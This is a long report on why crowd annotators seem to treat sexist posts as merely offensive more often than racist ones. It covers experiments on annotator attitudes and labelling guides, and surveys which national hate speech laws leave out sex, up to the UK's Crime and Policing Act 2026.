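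The table shows ratings from Wells and colleagues and Obermaier and colleagues, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. A positive difference means people judged the attack over gender less harshly.

| Experiment or survey | Wording | Measure | Ethnicity, race or religion | Gender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theocharis and colleagues, ten countries | Identical | Wanted removal or suspension | 74.2% | 69.2% | 5.0 |
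| Theocharis and colleagues, United States | Identical | Wanted removal or suspension | 60.3% | 47.9% | 12.4 |
| Munzert and colleagues | Partly identical | Hatefulness, compared with posts about conservatives | +7 | +4 | 3 |
| Obermaier and colleagues | Closely parallel | Incivility | 97.0 | 98.8 | −1.8 |
| Wells and colleagues | Not matched | Danger | 72.5 | 60.0 | 12.5 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because some report a percentage of people and others report points on a rating scale. Still, the gap in the unmatched survey is about four times as wide as the gap in the German and American experiment. The survey's participants were mostly male gamers, which may explain some of the difference, but the choice of claims probably explains some too.

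The best estimate is a gap of about three to five points in most places, and perhaps a larger one in the United States. That is smaller than the 12-point gap between race and gender in the English dataset of Toraman and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. The 12-point gap is in final labels, which depend on several annotators' votes as well as on their opinions.

Majority voting would widen a gap in opinion. Suppose annotators called the post from the ten-country experiment hate speech as often as Americans wanted it removed, which is 60.3% of the time for ethnicity and 47.9% for gender. If three annotators voted on each copy, about 65% of the ethnicity versions would be labelled hate speech, compared with about 47% of the gender versions. The gap would grow from 12 points to 18. At the ten-country average, it would grow only from five points to six, because large majorities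 would favour the label for both versions.

Leniency of this size could change the label of many borderline posts, but it is much too small to explain the individual votes at the start of the 2017 file. There, 62% of the tweets containing "n\*gga" got a vote for hate speech, compared with 10% of those with only a gendered insult. Most of that difference must come from the words or from what the tweets were about.

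## Does the result depend on who labels and what they are told?

The 2017 labels came from American crowd workers who had all read the same definition of hate speech. Other annotators, or the same ones with different instructions, might have separated hate speech from offensive language differently. A direct test would have several kinds of annotator label the same racist and sexist posts under several sets of instructions. The studies in this section each did part of that, mostly with sexism alone or racism alone. Together, they suggest that the instructions and the list of possible answers change labels more than the annotators' sex or opinions do.

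### Do men and sexists excuse sexism?

If leniency towards sexism explains the labelling gap, men would probably show more of it than women, but there isn't much evidence that they do. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 study by Wojatzki and colleagues in which 40 women and 40 men judged 400 German assertions about women. The women's and men's judgments were consistent with each other, particularly on the most misogynistic assertions. The study covered only sexism.

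Hettiachchi and colleagues' experiment was also limited to sexism. They collected tweets directed at seven public figures who were likely targets of misogynist abuse and had agreed to take part. Two of the researchers labelled 14,000 tweets, and a third, an expert on discrimination and media law, settled their disagreements. The team kept 140 tweets, 50 of them hateful. In the first round, 109 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not.

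Women called 42% of the tweets they labeled hate speech, and men 31%. The difference was statistically significant in the first round but not in the second, when the workers chose between several types of hate speech. Women and men agreed with the experts about equally often.

The workers' politics also made a difference. Unexpectedly, right-leaning workers called more tweets hate speech than left-leaning ones did (42% against 29%), and they agreed with the experts less often (63% against 70%). Someone who always answered "not hate speech" would have agreed with the experts on about 64% of the tweets, slightly more than the right-leaning workers did.

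The workers' mistakes went both ways. They chose "hate speech" 28% of the time for tweets that the experts considered not hateful. They also missed half of the hateful tweets, and 25 of their 47 judgements on threats and violent abuse were "not hate speech". In a 2016 paper, Waseem compared amateur annotators with experts and found the amateurs more likely to call a tweet hate speech, so inexperience doesn't automatically make annotators lenient. That comparison included both racism and sexism, but its annotators had no "offensive" label to choose instead.

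The Mechanical Turk workers also filled in a questionnaire measuring hostile sexism, which casts women as manipulative or out to exploit men, and benevolent sexism, the belief that women are admirable but need men's protection. Workers with higher scores tended to call more tweets hate speech, the opposite of what we would expect if sexist people excuse sexism. The correlation between a worker's score and the share of tweets they called hate speech was 0.13 for hostile sexism and 0.48 for benevolent sexism.

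People who think men should protect women may be quick to condemn insults to women. Or some workers may have agreed with whatever they read, in both the questionnaires and the tweets. Those who scored high on a scale of "moral integrity" also tended to call more tweets hate speech and to agree less with the experts, which looks more like careless clicking than high principles. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that sexist annotators are lenient toward sexism. The experiment is also weak evidence about annotators in general, because the workers barely agreed with one another (alpha 0.15).

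### Racist beliefs and stereotypes

Annotators' attitudes matter more clearly when the posts are racist. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five of the posts expressed anti-Black views without slurs or swearing, for example by complaining that there is no white history month. The more a participant agreed with racist statements in a standard questionnaire, the less racist they found these posts (r = −0.57). Differences in racist beliefs would account for about a third of the variation in ratings. In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, and the pattern was the same but less statistically certain.

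Conservative participants tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive and swearing as more offensive. Such an annotator might object to a rap lyric containing "b\*tch" but not to a politely worded racist remark, which would narrow the labelling gap or even reverse it.

This study covered only racism and didn't ask about hate speech. Racist people in it played down racism, but sexist people in the Mechanical Turk experiment did not play down sexism. This contrast counts against blaming the gap on prejudiced annotators, but it may not hold up, because the studies used different questions and the Mechanical Turk labels are noisy.

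*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a comparison, because its participants judged posts about both women and African Americans. The study gave 857 American adults a definition of hate speech and 56 posts from Gab, seven for each of eight groups: women, African Americans, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals and gay people. Trained annotators had disagreed about every post. Participants also rated a typical member of each group on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, using an eight-point scale.

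Participants labelled about 3% more posts about a group as hate speech for every extra point they gave that group for intelligence, which the researchers treated as a measure of competence. Their ratings of the group's warmth made no clear difference. The effect of the intelligence ratings is small. Moving a group from the bottom of the scale to the top would raise the number of hate speech labels by about 23%, which is less than one extra post for someone who had labelled three of the seven posts as hate speech.

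The effect also seems to be in the wrong direction, since it would produce the gap only if annotators thought women less competent than Black people. In the stereotype research that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite, Americans regard low-income Black people as one of the least competent groups. Their own study doesn't measure a gap between women and African Americans, because the posts about the two groups weren't matched and the main analysis pooled all eight groups.

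### A warning in one guide, a rule in another

Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that a word, however offensive, does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) gave nearly the opposite instruction to the people who labelled its 35,976 Nigerian tweets. Its guide defines a tweet as hateful if it "uses a sexist, racial or homophobic slur", or if it attacks, silences or negatively stereotypes a group with a protected characteristic, including sex and gender identity.

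Tonneau and colleagues' guide defines a sexist slur unusually broadly, as any statement that expresses hate towards women, whether through insults, sexual harassment, threats, stereotypes or objectification. Its definition of a racial slur covers only insults designed to denigrate people for their race or ethnicity. Under the guide, insults aimed at objects don't count as offensive, and a word that members of the group have reclaimed, such as "b\*tch", doesn't count as a slur.

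The two guides treat these four invented posts quite differently.

| Invented post | 2017 guide | NaijaHate guide |
|---|---|---|
| "That exam was a b\*tch" | Offensive or neither | Neutral, because it is about a thing |
| "Shut up, you stupid b\*tch" | Depends on whether the annotator thinks it demeans women | Hateful, because it uses a sexist slur |
| "My b\*tches are coming round tonight" (a woman about her friends) | Offensive or neither | Not hateful, because the word is reclaimed |
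| "Women are too stupid to vote" | Hate speech, if the annotator thinks it demeans the group | Hateful, because it attacks a protected group |

The second row matters most because so much abuse of women consists of insults to individual women. Tonneau and colleagues give "Nobody believes this ashawo (prostitute) woman" as an example of a hateful tweet. The 2017 annotators labeled many tweets containing "h\*e" as "offensive", which was reasonable given the warning they had received.

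The NaijaHate labels can't be used to check for the gap, because they don't show what share of the abuse of each group the annotators considered merely offensive. The dataset has the same three classes as the 2017 dataset, and its annotators recorded which groups the hateful tweets targeted. But offensive tweets have no target, because the guide defines them as abuse that isn't about identity. Once an annotator recognises that a tweet attacks women as women, the tweet is hateful by definition, and the same goes for Muslims, northerners and every other group.

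The rule therefore removes the gap whatever the annotators think of sexism. An annotator could still treat a sexist tweet leniently at an earlier step, by failing to see that the insult was related to the target's sex. The tweet would then be labeled "offensive" with no target, and nobody could find it by sorting the labels.

All three annotators agreed on 90% of the tweets, and alpha was 0.70, far above the 0.15 in the Mechanical Turk experiment. This higher agreement is hard to attribute to the guide alone, because Tonneau and colleagues also used a team of only four people, two women and two men from Nigeria's four most populous ethnic groups. Studies with a strict guide usually also have a small, well-briefed team.

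The share of abusive tweets labeled hateful also varied with how the tweets were sampled, even with the same guide and the same team. In a sample that Tonneau and colleagues built from slurs and the names of frequently attacked groups, 33% of tweets were hateful and 17% offensive, so hateful tweets made up about 66% of the abuse. In their random sample of 30,000 tweets, 0.16% were hateful and 1.6% offensive, so hateful tweets made up about 9% of the abuse.

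### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive guides, which collect annotators' opinions, from prescriptive ones, which impose a rule. Tonneau and colleagues chose a prescriptive guide and told their annotators to follow it strictly. The 2017 guide by Davidson and colleagues is harder to classify. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hate Speech Criteria* that Davidson and colleagues unintentionally wrote a descriptive definition because they never named the groups that hate speech can target.

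An annotator who thinks of hate speech as something that happens to racial and religious minorities could apply that idea without breaking any instruction. But the warning about offensive words was a rule that discouraged annotators from calling a tweet hate speech just because it contained "b\*tch". Because the instructions left some judgments to annotators and restricted others, the labels are hard to interpret. They are neither the product of a consistent rule nor a clean record of public opinion, although Davidson and colleagues read them as the latter when they wrote that people see sexist language as merely offensive.

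Khurana and colleagues recommend settling five points before annotation begins: which groups count as targets, whether these include dominant groups such as men or white people, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative remark qualifies, and what harm it might cause. Researchers who want to collect annotators' opinions can deliberately leave any of these open.

Their example shows how much detail a labeling guide needs. They argue that "They should lock you up!" is a threat but not hate speech, because nothing in it refers to the victim's group, and that adding a slur for that group makes it hate speech. This test works well for racial slurs, but it can't classify "They should lock you up, b\*tch!" unless the guide also specifies whether that word refers to women in general.

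Interviews with crowd workers give some idea of how people label when the instructions leave gaps. Hettiachchi and colleagues watched nine workers, none of whom had taken part in their experiment, label tweets while explaining their choices. Most put the instructions first, because a client can refuse to pay for work that doesn't follow them. One worker didn't always agree with clients' definitions but said, "you follow the rules". Another would use the client's definition if there was one and a personal idea of hate speech if there wasn't.

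A third worker had learned from earlier tasks to assume that "true hate speech" involved calls to violence, or at least something worse than political incorrectness. If the 2017 annotators had picked up a similar habit, they would have put most everyday sexism in the offensive class whatever they thought of it. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the habit is, but they suggest that a crowd worker's label may partly reflect instructions other researchers wrote for earlier tasks.

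Giving annotators a definition doesn't ensure that they agree. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which some annotators saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Seeing the definition brought their opinions partly into line with it, but agreement was still very low (alpha 0.29).

The answer options had a larger effect in the Mechanical Turk experiment. After the yes/no round, the same 109 workers judged 15 more tweets from the same collection, this time choosing between "not hate speech" and five kinds of hate speech, such as threats, sexualised abuse and "other contemptuous speech".

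| Workers' judgements | Yes/no question | Five kinds of hate speech, or none |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets called hate speech | 36% | 59% |
| Tweets that the experts considered hateful | 50% | 75% |
| Tweets that the experts considered not hateful | 28% | 50% |

The share of hate speech judgements rose by 23 points, about twice the difference between women and men or between left-leaning and right-leaning workers in the first round. The experts' labels were split in nearly the same proportions in both rounds, so the tweets can't explain much of the rise. The workers always answered the yes/no question first, so practice or boredom may have contributed. Still, a list on which five of the six answers are hate speech probably encourages people to find it. The 2017 annotators chose from three answers, one of which was hate speech.

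### One question or several?

Cercas Curry and colleagues object to the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" itself, because they see sexism as a matter of shared stereotypes and offence as a personal reaction. People can know a culture's stereotypes without believing them, and researchers can list them. Offence depends on what each person cares about. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning American flag, but that doesn't change what the act means.

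If hate and offence are separate, a post can be hateful without being offensive, or the reverse. An annotator who has to choose one label then can't describe many posts well.

| Invented post | Stereotype or attack on a group? | How offensive most people would find it | Likely label when only one is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This f\*cking exam" | No | Slightly | Offensive or neither |
| "Women need a man to look after them" | Yes | Slightly | Neither |
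| "Asians are all brilliant at maths" | Yes | Slightly | Neither |
| "Women are useless b\*tches" | Yes | Very | Hate speech or offensive |

In the last row, "hate speech" and "offensive" are both accurate. The 2017 scheme worded its middle option as "offensive but not hate speech", so annotators who chose it also had to deny that the tweet was hate speech. Some may have meant only that it was offensive. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that people might avoid the stronger label for views they partly share, because they don't want to call a statement sexist and then have to admit they agree with it. This would affect sexism more than racism if more people hold mildly sexist views than mildly racist ones, though the paper gives no figures on that.

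Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend using separate labels for hate and offence, and asking whether a post refers to stereotypes about a particular group. They also recommend recruiting annotators with experience of the prejudice in question. They cite a study in which White annotators were far less able than Black annotators to recognise anti-Black racism. The evidence for recruiting women to label sexism is weaker, since the women on Mechanical Turk agreed with the experts no more often than the men did. Cercas Curry and colleagues also say that belonging to the targeted group isn't always enough.

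Their test for hate speech misses "I hate women", which is clearly hateful but contains no stereotype, yet it counts the claim that women need protection as hate speech. The test also appeals to cultural norms, but people within one culture often disagree about sexism, so annotators don't know whose norms to apply.

Sang and Stanton take the opposite view, that annotators' disagreements contain information researchers should keep. They reason that some meanings are visible in the text while others depend on ideas readers bring with them, so two careful people can read a post differently without either making a mistake. They wrote 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence" and "The post judges people based on stereotypes", and had 170 people apply them to one hateful post and one neutral post. People's answers were related to personal characteristics such as age and personality,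 and to whether they called the post hate speech.

Two posts are too few to show whether people treat sexism differently from racism. The statements may also cover the two unequally, since one of the four statements about whom a post targets is about ethnic background and none is about sex.

Cercas Curry and colleagues want a ruling on what counts as sexist, and Sang and Stanton want a record of who thought what, but neither side would be happy with a majority vote of three anonymous workers. If two people miss the sexism in a post and one recognises it, the vote discards both the answer that Cercas Curry and colleagues would trust and the disagreement that Sang and Stanton would want to explain.

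Rahman and colleagues tried a version of separate questions on 4,999 tweets. Annotators first marked any language that was derogatory or incited violence, then any group it targeted, and finally decided whether the tweet was hateful. The separate questions made individual annotators consistent, with their final answers matching their earlier ones 94.5% of the time, but annotators agreed with one another much less (kappa 0.16).

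The 274 inconsistent tweets that the researchers discarded could help explain the labelling gap. In about half of them, an annotator called the tweet hateful without having marked both hostile language and a target. In many of the rest, an annotator presumably marked hostile language about a group and then answered "not hateful". If most of those tweets targeted women, that would be direct evidence that annotators recognise contempt for women and decline to call it hate speech. Checking this would require the discarded answers.

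There can't be many such tweets, which might mean the gap is small. But answering the detailed questions first may have pushed annotators towards a consistent verdict. To measure the gap, researchers could ask half the annotators for the verdict first. Asking separate questions may also partly close the gap, if people who have just marked a tweet as an attack on women find it harder to dismiss it as rude.

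### What training and longer guides changed

Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, designed their annotation partly in response to the 2017 finding, which they cite as an example of annotators' unconscious bias. They trained six annotators with a detailed codebook instead of using crowd workers, and had them read whole Reddit conversations in order, so they could see what a comment was replying to. Two or three people labelled each entry. When they disagreed, they met with a facilitator who knew the research on misogyny and talked until they agreed.

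The annotation produced 6,567 labels, 10.6% of them misogynistic. Before the meetings, kappa for whether an entry was misogynistic was 0.48. It was highest for misogynistic words such as "sl\*t" (0.56) and lowest for misogynistic personal attacks (0.15). Even trained annotators with a codebook agreed only slightly more often than by chance on when an insult to one woman is misogyny, and such insults caused the most trouble in the 2017 data.

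The annotators had been taught to look for misogyny, but in the final labels only half of the 64 personal attacks on a woman counted as misogynistic. The codebook treats "Hilary Clinton has no clue what she's talking about, idiot!" as an ordinary insult, for example. An annotator who calls such a tweet "offensive" isn't necessarily biased.

The meetings also had a large effect on the labels. Annotators had marked 149 entries as counter-speech, replies that challenge misogyny, but only ten kept that label after the discussions. One annotator had supplied 39% of the original labels. Discussion can correct one person's misunderstanding, but it can also give the facilitator great influence over the final dataset.

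*Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (Deligianni, Horne and Doumas, January 2026) presents a guide based on decades of psychological research into sexism. The guide covers, among other things, hostile and benevolent sexism, the belief that differences between the sexes are innate, racist stereotypes about women of colour, and the claim that feminism now oppresses men. Under it, "Men and women are already equal" and "Real men don't cry" both count as misogyny. Three annotators used the guide to label posts from four Reddit communities, two per post, and agreed with a kappa of 0.68.

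Deligianni and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 0.48 of Guest and colleagues. Part of the improvement may be an illusion, because kappa depends on how common the label is. About 43% of the newer posts were misogynistic, compared with 10.6% of the older entries. Suppose that two annotators, working independently, each judge 90% of posts correctly whether or not they are misogynistic. They will agree on 82% of posts in either dataset. But chance alone would give 51% agreement in the newer one and 70% in the older one, so:

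κ (43% misogynistic) = (0.82 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.64

κ (10.6% misogynistic) = (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.40

Equally skilled annotators would produce a difference of more than 0.2 even with the same guide. Deligianni and colleagues also left out the first week of labelling, when the annotators were still learning. In their study, only language models labelled the same posts with both guides, and the models' labels did change with the guide.

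They criticize the older guides for definitions that depend on what a writer meant to do, because annotators then have to guess at intentions. People often say sexist things without meaning any harm, and may even begin with "I'm not sexist, but". The 2017 definition has this weakness because it covers language intended to demean or insult a group. Somebody who uses "b\*tch" out of habit rarely intends to insult all women, so annotators who took the definition literally would have had good reason to choose "offensive". The intent behind the harshest racial slurs is much clearer.

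Neither set of trained annotators labelled racism, so their results can't show whether training closes the gap. Training could even create a gap in the other direction if annotators learned to recognise every subtle form of sexism but only the crudest racism. Deligianni and colleagues suspect that something like the reverse happened in the dataset of Waseem and Hovy, who took their criteria from critical race theory and used them for both racism and sexism. They think these criteria were too general to help annotators recognise the particular forms sexism takes, and that this may be why most of the disagreements in the dataset were about sexism.

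## Which hate speech laws cover race and religion but not sex?

The 2017 annotators had to decide for themselves which groups hate speech can target. In several countries, the list of groups protected by criminal law leaves out women. The offences of inciting hatred in England and Wales, Denmark and Ireland cover race, religion and sexual orientation but not sex. Davidson and colleagues described the same grouping. Poland's offence covers race and religion but neither sexual orientation nor sex.

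Hate speech laws and hate crime laws are easy to confuse, and some countries cover sex in one but not the other. Hate speech laws make it a crime to spread hatred of a group, even if the speaker does nothing else illegal. The offence is usually called incitement or stirring up hatred. Hate crime laws increase the punishment for an ordinary offence, such as assault, when the offender was hostile to the victim's group.

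### The international texts

The UN adopted its convention on racial discrimination in 1965. Article 4 requires states to punish the spread of ideas of racial superiority, along with incitement to racial discrimination or violence. The convention defines racial discrimination by race, colour, descent, and national or ethnic origin, so Article 4 lists neither religion nor sex.

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, requires states to prohibit "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The drafters knew that people also discriminate by sex, because other articles of the covenant forbid states to do so, but they left sex out of the provision on incitement.

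The European Union followed this pattern in its Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, which required member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, defined by "race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin". The preamble mentions groups defined by other criteria and gives "social status or political convictions" as examples. Those examples suggest that governments were thinking of people persecuted by communist regimes, whose crimes some members wanted the law to cover. They don't seem to have been worried about leaving out sex.

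EU law on this subject was extended to sex in 2024, through Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women. Article 8, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)105*, requires states to criminalise incitement to violence or hatred against a group "defined by reference to gender". The wording is close to that of the 2008 decision, but the offence applies only to material spread publicly by electronic means. It would not cover a speaker who incited hatred of women in a town square, whereas the 2008 decision covers the same speech about Muslims.

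Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write the directive into national law. Ireland chose to take part, but Denmark has an opt-out from this area of EU law, so it isn't bound and can keep a list of protected characteristics that omits sex.

Critics of the new offence were mostly worried about free expression. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected that the draft's threshold for criminal incitement was unclear. It also warned that careless definitions elsewhere in the draft could lead states to prosecute reproductive rights campaigners, many of them women.

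### Where national laws draw the line

In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 originally covered stirring up racial hatred. Parliament added religion in 2006 and sexual orientation in 2008. Threatening, abusive or insulting words can be enough for the racial offence, while the other two offences require threatening words and an intention to stir up hatred.

Denmark's section 266b makes it a crime to publicly threaten, scorn or degrade a group. Its grounds include race, skin colour, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and since 2022 also disability, gender identity, gender expression and sex characteristics. Sex is not on the list, so a Danish annotator who followed it would label contempt for trans people as hate speech, but not contempt for women.

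Articles 256 and 257 of Poland's penal code cover hatred and insults based on nationality, ethnicity, race, religion or lack of religion. In March 2025 the lower house of parliament voted to add disability, age, sex and sexual orientation. President Andrzej Duda objected on free speech grounds and sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled it unconstitutional that September. Poland still has to criminalise online incitement against women by June 2027.

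Ireland's 1989 incitement law covers race, nationality, religion, membership of the Traveller community and sexual orientation, but not gender. The government planned to replace it with a wider offence that included gender, but dropped that part of the bill in 2024 after a public argument about free speech. Parliament passed the rest, so Irish courts can now punish an assault more severely if hatred of women motivated it.

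Brazil's 1989 law on racism covers race, colour, ethnicity, religion and national origin. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered homophobia and transphobia until Congress legislated on them. The ruling didn't extend to misogyny, and in 2023 Senator Ana Paula Lobato introduced a bill to add misogyny to the law.

Germany's law is open-ended. Section 130 of the criminal code names national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and then adds "sections of the population". It was unclear whether this phrase included women, and a regional court in Bonn acquitted a man who had called women second-class human beings on his website and described them as closer to animals. In June 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne overturned the acquittal and held that the offence can protect women too. The wording of the law had not changed, and the Cologne court is not Germany's highest criminal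 court.

Canada, France and the Netherlands all list sex in their hate speech laws, but the Netherlands does so in only one of two offences. Canada's 1970 law covered colour, race, religion and ethnic origin, and Parliament added sex in 2014, in an act that dealt mainly with cyberbullying. France added sex to its press law in 2004, more than thirty years after criminalising incitement to racial hatred. In the Dutch criminal code, Article 137d, on inciting hatred, discrimination or violence, includes sex. Article 137c, on insulting a group, covers race, religion, sexual orientation and disability but not sex. Someone in the Netherlands who publicly called Muslims stupid because of their religion might at least face an investigation, while the same remark about women would not fall under Article 137c.

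Australia's laws are similarly divided. Under section 18C of the federal Racial Discrimination Act, people can sue over public acts that offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate others because of race, colour or origin. The federal crimes of urging or threatening violence against a group have covered sex since 2025. In New South Wales, the newer crime of inciting hatred covers only race. In response to a review of the state's hate laws, the NSW Government promised only to keep considering the remaining recommendations.

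Dutch and Australian laws protect more groups from incitement to violence than from insults. If people make similar distinctions, they would probably agree that a call to beat women is hate speech, but be less likely to agree that contempt for women is.

The United States has no general hate speech offence, because the First Amendment protects most hateful speech that isn't a threat or an incitement to imminent lawless action. St Paul, Minnesota, once banned symbols that aroused anger on the basis of "race, color, creed, religion or gender". The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in 1992 because it singled out particular subjects. Congress included gender in the federal hate crime law of 2009, which punishes violence.

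| Place | Main hate speech law | Grounds besides race and origin | Is sex covered? | Latest change or attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Public Order Act 1986 | Religion, sexual orientation | No | Government waiting for a review |
| Scotland | Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021 | Religion, age, disability, sexual orientation, transgender identity, sex characteristics | Planned from April 2027 | Regulations put to parliament in 2026 |
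| Ireland | Incitement to Hatred Act 1989 | Religion, Travellers, sexual orientation | No | Wider offence dropped in 2024 |
| Denmark | Penal code, section 266b | Religion, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and others | No | List extended in 2022 |
| Poland | Penal code, articles 256 and 257 | Religion or lack of it | No | Bill ruled unconstitutional in 2025 |
| Brazil | Law 7,716 of 1989 | Religion; homophobia and transphobia by court ruling | Not in the 1989 list | Bill to add misogyny introduced in 2023 |
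| Germany | Criminal code, section 130 | Religion, "sections of the population" | Yes, by court ruling | Cologne ruling in 2020 |
| Australia (federal) | Criminal Code | Religion, sexual orientation, disability and others | Yes, for urging or threatening violence | Sex added in 2025 |
| Canada | Criminal Code, sections 318 and 319 | Religion, age, sexual orientation, disability and others | Yes | Sex added in 2014 |
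| France | Press law of 1881 | Religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability | Yes | Sex added in 2004 |
| Netherlands | Criminal code, articles 137c and 137d | Religion, sexual orientation, disability | For incitement, not for insults | |
| United States | None | | | |

### Why the early laws left sex out

Legislators wrote most of the older laws in response to racist propaganda. Denmark passed its first version in 1939, when neighboring Germany was under antisemitic Nazi rule. At Christmas 1959, vandals painted swastikas on the synagogue in Cologne, and people copied them in many other countries over the following weeks. West Germany rewrote section 130 of its criminal code in 1960. The same incidents led the UN to start work on what became the 1965 convention on racial discrimination. Much of the support for the convention came from newly independent African and Asian states,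 which wanted action against apartheid and colonial racism.

Britain first made it a crime to stir up racial hatred in 1965, in an act that also dealt with discrimination against immigrants in public places. Canada set up its committee on hate propaganda the same year, after neo-Nazi groups had distributed antisemitic leaflets. Legislators were thinking of speakers who turn a majority against a minority, leading to persecution. Sexist speech didn't fit that pattern, because women are not a minority and live in the same families as the men who insult them.

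Some of these texts did not cover religion at first. In 1962 the UN General Assembly separated religious intolerance from racial discrimination and planned a convention on each, but states never agreed on the religious one. The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women has no equivalent of Article 4. It commits states to changing social and cultural patterns based on the idea that either sex is inferior, but not to punishing people who spread such ideas.

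This history explains the first lists of protected groups much better than the later ones. Denmark added sexual orientation in 1987 and England and Wales did so in 2008, so both had decided that hate speech laws could cover more than race and religion. By then they were leaving out sex for other reasons, which are explained most fully in the British debate.

### The Law Commission's two answers

The Law Commission is the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales. In *Reforms to hate crime laws to make them fairer* (2020), it proposed making sex or gender a protected characteristic for the first time. Its final report, published in December 2021 after a public consultation, recommended adding sex or gender to the offences of stirring up hatred but not to the rest of hate crime law.

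The Commission judged each characteristic by whether people commit crimes against others because of it, whether those crimes do extra harm, and whether hate crime law is a suitable remedy. It accepted that women and girls are often attacked because of their sex, so the argument was about whether hate crime law is a suitable remedy.

The Commission struggled with crimes such as rape and domestic abuse. If hate crime law applied to them, a prosecutor seeking an aggravated conviction would also have to prove hostility to women. A jury might convict a rapist of the ordinary offence but not the aggravated one, which would imply that the rape had nothing to do with misogyny. If the law excluded those crimes, it would leave out much of the worst violence against women and protect them mainly in less common situations. The Commission thought the first option could do harm and the second would be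 a token gesture.

In either case, hostility is hard to prove in court because misogyny often appears in "subtle and ingrained ways", according to the UK Government's *Making misogyny a hate crime*, which summarises the report.

These objections don't apply to stirring up hatred in the same way. The offence has no underlying rape or assault for a jury to grade, and the evidence is usually a text or recording that openly attacks a group. The Commission was also concerned about online communities of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners, some of whom have praised or committed murder. In later answers, the Law Commission (2025) listed the new stirring-up offence among its most important recommendations, along with a review of whether public sexual harassment should be an offence.

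The Commission thought that hate speech law should cover misogynist propaganda and that much violence against women was better dealt with elsewhere, so it did not rank sexism below racism. Anyone who cites its report as evidence that British lawyers don't regard sexism as hate is relying on the part about violence and overlooking the part about speech.

The International Network for Hate Studies still favored a wider law. In *A Response to the Law Commission’s Hate Crime Law Final Report*, it argued that leaving sex out signals to the public that prejudice against women doesn't deserve to be called hate crime. It also expected that the country would still lack national figures on misogynist crime, and thought the law would miss a chance to change sexist attitudes by condemning them.

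The argument about proof is weaker than the one about rape. In *Hate crime law reform in England and Wales*, criminologist Mark Walters reports that his team found courts often refused to see hostility in crimes against disabled people, because offenders seemed to have chosen them as easy targets. The Commission proposed loosening the test to include prejudice as well as hostility, rather than removing disability from the law. A looser test might have made subtle misogyny easier to prove too, although it would not have addressed the problem of juries grading rapes.

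### What Parliament did in 2026

In 2023, the Conservative government accepted the Commission's advice against adding sex. Labour ministers then did nearly the reverse of what the Commission had recommended, adding sex to aggravated offences but not to the stirring-up offences.

Under section 145 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, assault, criminal damage, harassment and some public order offences are aggravated if the offender shows hostility based on the victim's sex around the time of the offence, or is partly motivated by hostility towards people of that sex. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the change would make tackling misogyny part of the government's approach to hate crime, and connected it to a promise to halve violence against women and girls within a decade. The section was not in force when the Act became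 law, and the official text still described it as prospective in July 2026.

The list excludes rape, so the change avoids the Commission's worst case, but it covers the assaults that make up much domestic abuse. Prosecutors will have to decide when to argue that a man who hit his partner was hostile to her as a woman.

Once section 145 starts, a man who shoves a woman at a bus stop and shouts that women are vermin could be guilty of an aggravated assault. If he posts the same sentence about all women online, he commits no stirring-up offence, though he might if he had written it about Black people. The law would then treat hostility shown to one woman more seriously than hatred spread about women in general, the opposite of the rule annotators apply when they reserve "hate speech" for attacks on groups.

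Courts, like annotators, will also have to decide whether calling a woman a "b\*tch" while hitting her shows hostility based on her sex or only anger with her. Judges have been ready to infer racial hostility from a few words. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld a conviction that rested on the phrase "bloody foreigners". The 2026 Act does not list words that show hostility based on sex.

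Opponents in the House of Lords feared that a longer list of protected groups would set those groups against one another. One speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) cited John Davidson, a man with Tourette's syndrome who had involuntarily shouted a racial slur. According to the speaker, commentators wouldn't accept that he had meant no offence, which brought race and disability into conflict. A supporter replied that aggravated offences need stronger evidence than longer sentences do, because prosecutors must prove hostility as part of the crime itself. The supporter also said that the Law Commission had recommended the extension to disabled people, LGBT people and sex in 2021, but the Commission had not recommended including sex.

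The women's group Labour Women's Declaration objects in *Proposed 2026 Hate Crime Legislation Amendment* (2026) that ministers introduced the change late, with almost no debate in either house.

Legal Futures' *The overlooked hate crime reform in Crime & Policing Act* notes that the Act refers to hostility related to sex, not misogyny, so it protects men as well. Some people support this neutral wording because they want one rule for everyone, while others think it hides a problem that mostly affects women. In Scotland, this objection kept sex out of the law for a time.

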